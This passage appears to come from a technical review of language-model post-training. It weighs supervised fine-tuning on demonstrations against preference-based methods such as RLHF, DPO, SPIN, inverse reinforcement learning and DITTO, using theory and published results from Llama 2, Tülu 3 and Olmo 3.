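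Two other papers also attribute much of the difference to data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the demonstrations to close the gap. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that the source and number of demonstrations strongly affect how well SFT generalises. Its researchers mixed their data carefully and allowed as many sampled answers for building the SFT dataset as reinforcement learning used. SFT then generalised better than reinforcement learning in some cases, helped by demonstrations that covered rarer ways of solving a problem.

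These replies show that "SFT memorizes" does not hold as a general law. The original result still matters because many real datasets look more like the narrow one. A developer has to know which features of a prompt to vary, which is easier for a card game with one changeable rule than for an assistant that has to handle any request. SFT also loses much of its compute advantage if it involves generating as many answers as reinforcement learning does.

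Some researchers now combine fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) still assume that copying reference solutions can lead to memorisation, especially when the solutions are far from what the model would write. When their model fails a problem, they show it part of the solution as a hint and let it write its own answer. If an automatic check scores that answer higher than the model's unaided attempts, they fine-tune the model on it without the hint, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The model still learns from demonstrations, but it has written them itself.

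## What theory says about learning from good examples alone, and how it has been tested

Schulman's argument about unknown facts applies only when the writer of a demonstration knows something that the model does not. Other arguments for preference feedback would apply even if the model knew every fact in its demonstrations. Each has a serious counterargument, and some researchers have tried reinforcement learning with demonstrations alone in response.

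### Copying the whole mix of answers

Suppose that writers give careful answers 70% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time, and that nothing in the prompts shows which to expect. If a model gives careful answers with probability $q$, its average SFT loss from this choice is

$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.7, so the ideal imitator is careless 30% of the time. A model that was careful 94.5% of the time would have a higher loss, 0.91, so SFT would train it to be careless more often.

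The same holds for any mix of answers. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising a measure of the difference between the writers' answers and the model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\sum_y p_{\text{writers}}(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_{\text{writers}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

This is zero only when the model $\pi$ gives every answer the same probability as the writers do. The model is penalised heavily for giving a low probability to anything the writers sometimes do, so it learns to give some probability to all of it, including the mistakes. Swapping the two distributions would instead penalise the model for writing things the writers rarely write, and the model could then settle on one common kind of answer. That version is harder to train on because nobody knows how likely a human writer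 was to produce a given answer. Sun concludes that SFT is better suited to tasks with a narrow range of good answers.

RLHF can change the mix. If judges prefer the careful answer 88% of the time, an accurate reward model scores it about 2 points higher. The best solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the SFT model's odds by $e^{2/\beta}$, which with $\beta$ at 1 gives

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times e^{2} \approx 17.2$$

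Odds of 17.2 to 1 mean that the model is careful about 94.5% of the time. But the formula amplifies whatever judges prefer. If judges preferred the careless answers just as strongly, perhaps because those answers sound more confident, the model would be careful only 24% of the time.

A developer could instead filter the demonstrations. Suppose a filter has the same 12% error rate as the judges above, so it keeps 88% of the careful answers and 12% of the careless ones. The remaining demonstrations are then 94.5% careful, and ideal SFT on them gives exactly the same model as RLHF did, but the filter discards about a third of the data. In this example the improvement comes from the judgements, whether they are used in a filter or a reward. But the filter is a form of indirect preference feedback, and it can select only from answers that somebody has already written.

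The software could also always choose the most probable answer, which here would be the careful one. That works only when good answers are also the most common. If writers were careful only 40% of the time, the same setting would make the model careless every time.

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) found some evidence that the range of good answers matters. Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned GPT-2 on GPT-4's replies to harmful requests, and publicly available reward models scored its replies higher than GPT-4's. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on GPT-4's replies to requests for help, it fell short of GPT-4. They attribute this to the greater variety of helpful answers. That may be part of the reason, but a model with two billion parameters would probably have fallen short of GPT-4 on general requests anyway.

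### Errors that accumulate

A long answer gives a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose each token has an independent 0.1% chance of containing an error from which the answer can't recover. The share of answers of $H$ tokens that contain such an error is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^H$$

An error rate of 0.1% per token would spoil 10% of 100-token answers, 39% of 500-token answers and 86% of 2,000-token answers. To spoil only 1% of 500-token answers, a model would need an error rate of about 0.002% per token.

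Independent errors would hurt any model that writes one token at a time, however its developers trained it. The objection to SFT in particular is that one error may cause more, because after an early mistake the model has to continue from text unlike anything in its demonstrations, where its predictions are likely to be worse.

Researchers met this problem in robotics and self-driving cars, where training a system to copy an expert's recorded actions is called *behaviour cloning*. SFT is behaviour cloning for text. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the classic analysis to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Say each token can earn one point, and the model makes an error on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tokens when it follows the expert's text. It then makes about $\varepsilon H$ errors in an answer, and each could cost up to $H$ points, so the total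 loss can reach

$$\varepsilon H \times H = \varepsilon H^2$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 and $H$ at 500, that loss is 250 of the 500 available points. If the model recovered immediately and lost only one point per error, it would lose half a point in total.

The usual remedy in robotics is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. A language model can't delete a token, but it can write that its last step was wrong and try again. Demonstrations can include such corrections. Practice at correcting mistakes also helps, as it did in Chu and colleagues' card game.

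Foster and colleagues also question whether longer answers must be worse at all. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one SFT uses, and proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total reward for an answer, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length $H$ does not appear, so longer answers do not require more demonstrations if $R$ is fixed, as it is when one judges an answer as a whole.

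The proof compares whole answers instead of counting mistakes token by token. The model and the expert have written the same text until the first token on which they differ, so the chance that they differ somewhere is the same whether one follows the expert's text or the model's. The 39% calculation assumed that the error rate per token stays fixed as answers grow longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from, so under this theorem that rate can fall as the length rises.

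The theorem assumes that the expert always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which human writers do not, and that one of the available models matches the expert exactly. When the expert's answers vary, the guarantee improves only with the square root of $n$, so halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each token is rewarded separately, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. Asking the expert for corrections does not remove that growth without further assumptions.

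Foster and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. When they lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps, the imitators fell no further behind their experts. They also trained a small GPT-2-style model to close a series of brackets in the right order by imitating another such model. With a fixed number of demonstrations, this imitator did worse as the strings grew longer. The researchers attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and the size of the expert's weights did increase with length. This does not contradict the theorem, but length reduced performance most on the bracket task, which is the most like writing of the three.

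### Judging can be easier than writing

In OpenAI's summarisation study, the SFT model could barely predict which summaries people preferred, while a reward model trained on comparisons did so fairly well. The reason to then use that reward model for reinforcement learning is less clear, because DPO can train the language model directly on the same comparisons.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons it was trained on. When it scores the language model's new answers, it adds no new information about those preferences, and some of what it learned may be lost.

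They also proved that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons produce the same model under two assumptions. The first is that the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that language models define when an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The second is that training always finds the best solution. A version of the theorem with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model also holds, under somewhat stronger assumptions.

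In practice, the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia, a family of small open models, on OpenAI's Reddit summarisation data in two ways. The first was ordinary DPO on the human comparisons. For the second, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The SFT model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. Both methods used the same training algorithm, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version trained on its own summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. A round of this training also improved a model already trained with ordinary DPO.

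Several simpler explanations fit the results poorly. If extra samples merely made training easier, adding more should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the win rate. If the reward model's advantage came from learning from a wider range of summaries, it should have disappeared when all the comparisons came from a single SFT model, but it did not.

Swamy and colleagues instead propose that the rule for recognising a good answer is often simpler than the rule for writing one, which they call a *generation-verification gap*. For example, checking a route through a maze requires knowing where the walls and the exit are, while walking through it requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the simpler rule, and reinforcement learning can then search for a model that satisfies it. A model trained directly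 on the comparisons has to learn the harder rule from the same data. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it assumes perfect training and doesn't account for which solutions are easy to learn.

Tests with reward models of different sizes gave some support to this idea. A reward model much smaller than the summarising model chose among that model's summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. A reward model that gave each summary a single score also predicted held-out preferences better than one that computed its score from token probabilities, as DPO in effect does.

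The researchers then tried two tasks on which the gap should be small:

- **Two-word summaries.** Writing two words involves little planning, so it should be about as hard as judging them. Training on the model's own summaries added about one point to the win rate at most.
- **Overlap with a reference summary.** ROUGE-L scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. Anyone who knew the reference well enough to judge could simply copy it. Training on the model's own summaries brought no improvement, although another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

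Both results fit the prediction, but they may have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement of any kind. In the overlap test, the reward model had no access to the reference for a new post, so its scores may have been inaccurate. All the experiments used small models and variants of one task. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the alternatives.

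If the explanation is right, it is the strongest reason to expect reinforcement learning to do better on tasks that are easy to check and hard to do. It also predicts that this advantage should disappear with unlimited data. That would apply to demonstrations too, since a model with enough of them could learn the harder rule directly.

### Preferences or the model's own answers

Unlike SFT, RLHF gives the model judgements about quality and trains it on answers it wrote itself. If training on the model's own answers provided most of the benefit by itself, a developer would not need to collect preferences.

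In theory, a learner may need both to act for itself and to see how good its options are. Foster and colleagues built a two-step task with a complicated expert who acts partly at random. A learner that acts for itself and sees a score for each of its options can learn the task in a few attempts. A learner that sees scores only for the expert's recorded actions needs far more examples, and so does one that acts for itself but learns only what the expert would have done. The task is artificial, and the scores contain more information than a human comparison does, so the result shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that chat is one of them.

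Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, tests the second ingredient without new preference feedback. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) began with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and had it answer 50,000 prompts from its SFT data. They then trained it with a loss much like DPO's, using each demonstration as the better answer and the model's own as the worse one. The newly trained model wrote the answers for the next round.

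SPIN raised the model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks, from 58.14 to 63.16, and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. More SFT on the same data brought no gain or made the model worse. Chen and colleagues report that SPIN performed at least comparably to DPO training on 62,000 additional preference examples. They describe the demonstrations as human-annotated, but one begins "I don't have access to current data", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it. If so, the data may already contain indirect preference feedback.

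The gain is puzzling, because SPIN and SFT have the same goal. Chen and colleagues proved that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues went further and showed that a simplified SPIN, with a linear loss and fresh samples, makes exactly the same average update as SFT. The extra term, which lowers the probability of the model's own answers, averages to zero:

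$$\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x) = \nabla \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for the rate of change as the model's parameters change. If training pushes down the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it, the pushes cancel because the probabilities must still sum to one. The actual SPIN method avoids this result because it samples its answers before each round and uses a curved loss, which puts more weight on prompts where the demonstration is not yet clearly ahead of the sampled answer. Since the demonstrations are SPIN's only source of information about quality, its gains must come from how it learns from them.

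### Learning a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to score demonstrations above the language model's own answers, then trained the language model to score highly. They also developed a version that needs less compute and has no separate reward model. SPIN is a special case of this version.

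Suppose a model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third. Plain SFT pushes that answer's probability towards 100%. If that answer's reward can exceed those of the other answers by at most 2 points, and the penalty weight is 1, inverse reinforcement learning stops at about 79% and leaves about 11% for each of the others. This could preserve useful behaviour from pretraining that the demonstrations don't cover.

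Li and colleagues also trained models on only the preferred answers from Anthropic's preference data, then compared the probabilities the models gave to preferred and rejected answers on new prompts. The SFT model tended to give higher probabilities to the rejected answers, while the models trained with inverse reinforcement learning gave higher probabilities to the preferred ones.

The benchmark gains were small. With the 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues used, the less compute-intensive method raised the leaderboard average from 59.48 to 61.03 at its best setting, while two rounds of SPIN reached 61.02. Other settings scored between 59.85 and 60.71, so the setting affected the score more than the choice of method did. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best average was 37.69, compared with 37.27 for SFT.

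One of their experiments addresses the objection that a developer could just filter the demonstrations. They used a public reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring answers from about 160,000. The version with a separate reward model then got better results from those answers than SFT did, so even after filtering, SFT had not learned everything it could from the demonstrations. But the public reward model used to select the answers was also used to score the results, and it had been trained using human preferences.

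Sun and van der Schaar also point out that a reward model trained to tell GPT-4's demonstrations from a small model's answers may learn to recognise GPT-4's choice of verbs or layout rather than the quality of the answers. They instead trained the reward model to compare the small model's answers before and after SFT, treating the later ones as better. Both sets come from nearly the same model, so more of the difference between them should reflect what SFT taught.

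They then sampled many answers from the SFT model and kept the one that this reward model scored highest. GPT-4 compared these answers with those of the SFT model, and with answers that a reward model trained on human preferences had selected in the same way:

| Task | Opponent of the demonstration-based reward | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SFT model | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
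| Harmlessness | Preference-based reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | SFT model | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness | Preference-based reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The demonstration-based reward did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness than the one based on human comparisons, so the two did about equally well overall. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. The reward may have selected answers that resembled GPT-4's, which would raise this method's scores more than those of a method based on human preferences.

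### Going further in the same direction

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, avoid training a reward model altogether. They run SFT, then use the change it made as the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \log p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

An answer scores highly if SFT made it more probable. The model then writes its own answers, and PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains it to write answers that score higher. This step doesn't need a demonstration for each prompt, so a developer can use many more prompts.

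This reward can take a model beyond the mix of answers in its demonstrations. Suppose the base model is careful half the time and SFT raises that to 70%. With a penalty weight of 0.5 for moving away from the SFT model, the RLHF formula gives odds of $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or about 12.7 to 1, so the optimal model would be careful 93% of the time. The method only continues the change SFT began, without anyone having judged careful answers to be better. If the base model had been careful 80% of the time and SFT had lowered that to 70%, the same calculation would lower it further, to 44%.

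Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Tülu 2's demonstrations and took the prompts for PPO from another dataset. The averages below also include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Training of Mistral 7B | IFEval | GSM8K | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.6 | 37.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 21.8 |
| SFT | 42.5 | 46.5 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 30.0 |
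| Longer SFT | 39.2 | 29.0 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 24.2 |
| SPIN | 45.1 | 43.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 28.3 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 47.6 | 46.9 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 32.4 |

Self-Rewarding PPO had the best average, 2.5 points above SFT's. SPIN's average was lower than SFT's, so its earlier gains may not carry over well to other data. Self-Rewarding PPO also seems to have made answers longer, since its AlpacaEval win rate nearly tripled without the length adjustment but rose much less with it.

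With Llama 3 8B, the method scored 41.5 on IFEval, compared with 28.4 for SFT and 31.1 for PPO with a public reward model trained on preferences. This is the most direct evidence that preferences may not be what SFT lacks. But IFEval checks explicit instructions, such as a word limit. Zhang and colleagues give no score for the preference-based version on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended conversation, where one would expect that version to help most.

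Better demonstrations made a larger difference than the new reward. When the researchers added 9,000 GPT-4 answers to Mistral's SFT data, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 9.0 to 22.6, about four times the gain from Self-Rewarding PPO. The added answers also lowered its GSM8K score from 46.5 to 35.2, which Self-Rewarding PPO then raised to 41.4. Self-Rewarding PPO may be more useful for repairing damage from narrow demonstrations than for improving ordinary conversation.

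### Learning from a few examples by one person

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted a model to write like a particular person after seeing fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, starts with a little SFT. The model then writes its own answers, adding new ones as training continues. DPO trains it on a ranking that puts the demonstrations first, the current model's answers second, and answers from earlier versions of the model last.

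In a test on 20 authors, with seven demonstrations each, GPT-4 judged which text sounded more like the author's. On average, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with the other methods, SFT won 65% and SPIN won 57%. The researchers then asked 16 people to write or edit a few emails and to choose between models' attempts at new ones. DITTO won 68.8% of these comparisons and SFT won 55.5%. GPT-4 won 51.6% when its prompt contained the person's examples and 46.9% when people wrote their own prompts.

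Much of DITTO's advantage came from having the model write new answers as it trained. When the model wrote all its answers at the start instead, its win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. The demonstrations were the same, so this is good evidence that training on up-to-date answers can help without any further judgements. But when the researchers updated the reference model in each round as well as the answers, as SPIN does, the win rate dropped to 45.8%. They suspect that the model overfitted to its few examples.

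DITTO adapts an existing assistant rather than making one from a base model, since it starts from Mistral's instruction-tuned model. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on the same demonstrations, it won only about 10% of its comparisons with DITTO. They concluded that a handful of examples can't teach both instruction following and a personal style.

### When the demonstration is not the better answer

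These methods need no new preference labels because they use the demonstrations as the standard. SPIN and DITTO treat a demonstration as better than anything the model writes. Sun and van der Schaar's reward and Self-Rewarding PPO assume only that SFT moved the model in the right direction. They can therefore take the model beyond the demonstrations, but they also strengthen any bad habit the model learned from SFT.

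The assumption that demonstrations are better than the model's own outputs is reasonable for DITTO, since people are good judges of what sounds like them. It is weaker for a general assistant, which may already write better code or clearer explanations than the person who supplied the example. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to SPIN. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can surpass its demonstrators, but only if the demonstrations fall far enough short of the best achievable result and the trained model ends up close enough to it. Checking these conditions would require knowing the true reward.

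Training a model to favour the better of two answers can be a mistake if that answer contains details the model has not learned, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment with biographies. A judge who compares two of the model's own answers can choose the one that stays within what the model has learned, but SPIN and DITTO always favour the demonstration, even when it contains such details.

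## What developers' published training recipes show

Self-play and learned rewards can get more out of demonstrations, but most developers who publish their training recipes still add preference feedback after SFT. They give practical reasons for this, and some also report scores after each training stage.

### Why Meta stopped buying demonstrations

*Llama 2* reports that many of the project's researchers initially favoured demonstrations. A 200-token answer gives the model 200 targets to learn from, while a comparison gives it one preference label, and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. Meta nevertheless collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons per demonstration.

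Meta's researchers compared annotators' answers with answers sampled from the SFT model on 180 examples and were surprised to find that the model's were often as good. Having annotators write more demonstrations looked like a poor use of their time, which helped persuade Meta to shift annotation effort to comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale.

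Meta's developers found reinforcement learning effective for its cost in money and time when training Llama 2. They suggest it might give better results than SFT because people are probably more consistent at judging answers than at writing them. Even skilled writers differ a lot, and SFT trains the model to imitate the full range of their writing. Over successive RLHF versions of Llama 2, the worst answers gradually disappeared.

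RLHF also made factual answers more consistent. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts, at several levels of randomness. As the randomness rose, the RLHF model kept giving much the same answer to a factual prompt but still varied its poems. The test used only 20 prompts, but it suggests that RLHF need not reduce variety for every kind of prompt.

The developers' boldest claim is that an SFT model can write no better than its best annotators, whereas people can judge work they could not have produced. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) offers some support. The researchers hired professional writers to compose the assistant's side of conversations, and crowd workers preferred the responses of Anthropic's RLHF model to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers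 warn that the test was not adversarial and may not represent real tasks. Anthropic had also trained the model on crowd workers' choices, so its responses were already adapted to such judges' preferences, an advantage the writers presumably lacked.

Meta's account explains a choice but doesn't report an experiment comparing demonstrations and comparisons on equal budgets. The check on 180 examples suggests that the model's answers had become about as good as those of the writers Meta paid. It doesn't show what better writers could have added, or what Meta could have achieved if it had spent the money for 1.4 million comparisons on demonstrations aimed at the model's known weaknesses.

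### Comparing the current model's own answers

Annotators can compare replies from the latest model, whereas a set of demonstrations stays the same as the model changes. At Anthropic, crowd workers held open-ended conversations with an assistant and picked the better of two possible replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues retrained the reward model and the assistant about once a week, then had crowd workers talk to the new assistant. Crowd workers judged the assistant clearly better after these rounds, which also added more very good answers of a kind that earlier models had seldom produced to the data. The researchers also ran experiments with datasets of equal size to check that the gain didn't come merely from having more data.

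Bai and colleagues used almost no demonstrations. All their fine-tuning was reinforcement learning, apart from a step that trained the model to behave as if it had been given a helpful prompt, which they liken to simple prompting. A developer can therefore make considerable progress with preferences and very little SFT, at least when a prompt can already turn the base model into a rough assistant. Bai and colleagues expect human feedback to have the greatest advantage where people have complicated intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules.

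Meta also collected its comparisons weekly, because the reward model needed examples of answers from each new version of the model. A developer that trains only on a fixed set of demonstrations avoids this continuing expense.

The weekly rounds did not fix everything. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse at rhyming than earlier ones, and the developers recovered the skill by training on the best answers from all previous versions. The early RLHF models also forgot standing instructions, such as a request to answer briefly, after a few turns. Meta's remedy was a form of SFT:

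1. The developers attached the instruction to every user message in a conversation and sampled answers from the latest RLHF model.
2. They deleted the instruction from all the messages except the first.
3. They fine-tuned the model on the result, leaving the earlier turns out of the loss.

The model then followed such instructions for more than 20 turns. In this case, well-designed demonstrations fixed a reliability problem that remained after preference training.

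Comparisons also become less informative as the two answers get closer in quality. Meta's safety reward model matched annotators' choices 94.3% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but 55.3% of the time, little better than chance, when they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure. For the helpfulness reward model, the rate fell from 80.7% to 54.7%. Annotators also agreed less with one another on close pairs. If a model writes only good answers, its developer may therefore learn little from comparing them.

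### What each stage adds

Two projects at the Allen Institute for AI report scores after every stage. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for maths and precise instructions. They built as many as 354,192 comparisons, many of them between the SFT model's answers and those of other models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied the same three stages to their own base models, producing "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly.

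Each cell below gives the score after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. The two projects ran their tests differently, so the useful comparisons are within a cell.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 |
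| AlpacaEval 2 (AI judge) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 |
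| MATH (competition maths) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 |
| BigBenchHard (varied reasoning) | 69.7 → 68.7 → 69.0 | 82.6 → 84.8 → 85.0 | 51.0 → 69.3 → 71.2 | 69.0 → 82.1 → 84.0 | 84.1 → 83.7 → 86.6 |
| Safety (average of several tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |

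DPO raised scores most consistently on AlpacaEval, where every model except the Think one gained more than 20 points. For Tülu 3 70B, AlpacaEval accounts for more than half of the rise in the 12-test average from 72.6 to 76.2. GPT models judged both the AlpacaEval responses and many of the training comparisons, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT models prefer.

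The maths gains are harder to dismiss because the answers are right or wrong. DPO raised MATH scores by 9 to 15 points for the four models that don't reason at length, and the final stage added more points for the Olmo models. DPO also raised Tülu 3's TruthfulQA scores by 9 points at 8B and 12 at 70B. But neither later stage made much lasting difference to PopQA scores, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

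Only the smallest Tülu model clearly got better at following explicit instructions after DPO. Training with verifiable rewards helped the Olmo models more than DPO did, probably because a program can check requirements such as "write exactly three paragraphs" and the developers trained on tasks of that kind.

Safety scores were highest right after SFT in three of the five models, and four of the five finished below their SFT score. Each recipe's SFT data included around 100,000 safety prompts, so these models trained on far more refusals than the 13 in *LIMA*. With that much data, demonstrations alone produced safety scores of 89% or more in every model except the Think model.

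The SFT versions were respectable assistants. Tülu 3 70B averaged 72.6 after SFT, while Meta's finished assistant, built from the same base model, averaged 74.1. The averages include safety scores, which favor the SFT model, and without them the gap widens from 1.5 points to about 3. Other AI assistants wrote many of the demonstrations, so the result counts as training "without preference feedback" only under the loose reading of that phrase.

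### When more imitation stops helping

The stage-by-stage scores can't show whether DPO helped because of the comparisons or because it brought new answers to learn from. Ettinger and colleagues separated the two. They had a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B, answer the same prompts, and labelled the strong model's answer as the better one without anyone reading either. They call this *delta learning*, because the signal lies in the difference between the two answers. Starting from one SFT checkpoint of the 7B Think model, they tried more SFT on the strong model's answers alone and DPO on the pairs:

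| Model | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the strong model's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on strong and weak answers | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

More SFT on the stronger model's answers lowered every score, even though that model averaged 83.2 on the same tests, 13 points above the model being trained. DPO used the same answers as its preferred examples and raised most of the scores. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new answers were worse than the ones the model had already learned from. That is possible, but the stronger model's lead counts against it. A poor match between the two models' reasoning could also explain the drop.

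This is among the best evidence that training on more demonstrations can stop helping. It is weaker evidence for preference feedback, because nobody judged which answer was better. The developers assumed that the larger model's was, and the student learned from the contrast. Given up to 32 attempts at each competition problem, the DPO model was also more likely than the SFT model to solve it at least once, so the gain didn't come merely from making good answers more frequent.

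The researchers then tested reinforcement learning with and without DPO before it, in single runs of 1,000 steps:

| Training of Olmo 3 7B Think | Average of 10 tests | IFEval | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 | 45.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 | 48.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 | 42.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 | 50.2 |

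Leaving out DPO lowered the average score by about two points but did not lower the IFEval score. A recipe without preference pairs therefore comes close to the full recipe on tasks that a program can check. It still used preferences, because a language model scored the answers to general chat prompts during reinforcement learning.

Preference data also has limits. When Ettinger and colleagues updated their older comparison data with a better judge and better answers, the average score hardly moved (55.4 against 55.5). They think the answers had become too uniformly good to contrast, the same problem Meta had with close pairs. The score rose to 57.4 once they included answers from weak models and used the worst answer in each set as the rejected one, and to 60.4 when they added pairs made by delta learning. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so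 the idea that comparisons scale where demonstrations don't needs some qualification.

### Choosing an SFT model to train further

When reinforcement learning follows SFT, the SFT model with the best scores may not be the best starting point. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small base models on about 100,000 correct solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote for logic puzzles. They varied the loss, for example by training only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability, and then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning. The rankings changed substantially. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the loss that ranked first after SFT ranked last after reinforcement learning, behind ordinary SFT.

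Their explanation is that SFT trains a model on the teacher's path through a problem, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own. Suppose the teacher usually follows step A with steps B and C, and the student almost never would. SFT on this solution makes the student more likely to take step A, which leads somewhere it can't continue well. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on each token by a weight that reflects how plausible the rest of the solution is for the student:

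$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the student, $T$ is the length of the solution, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Suppose the teacher gives B and C probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.1 and 0.2. With no discount ($\gamma = 1$), the weight on A is 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03, so A has almost no effect on training.

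In the most favourable logic-puzzle result, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 38.3% of puzzles after reweighted SFT and reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary SFT and the same reinforcement learning. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the main tests had answers that a program could check, so the size of the effect in a large general assistant is unknown.

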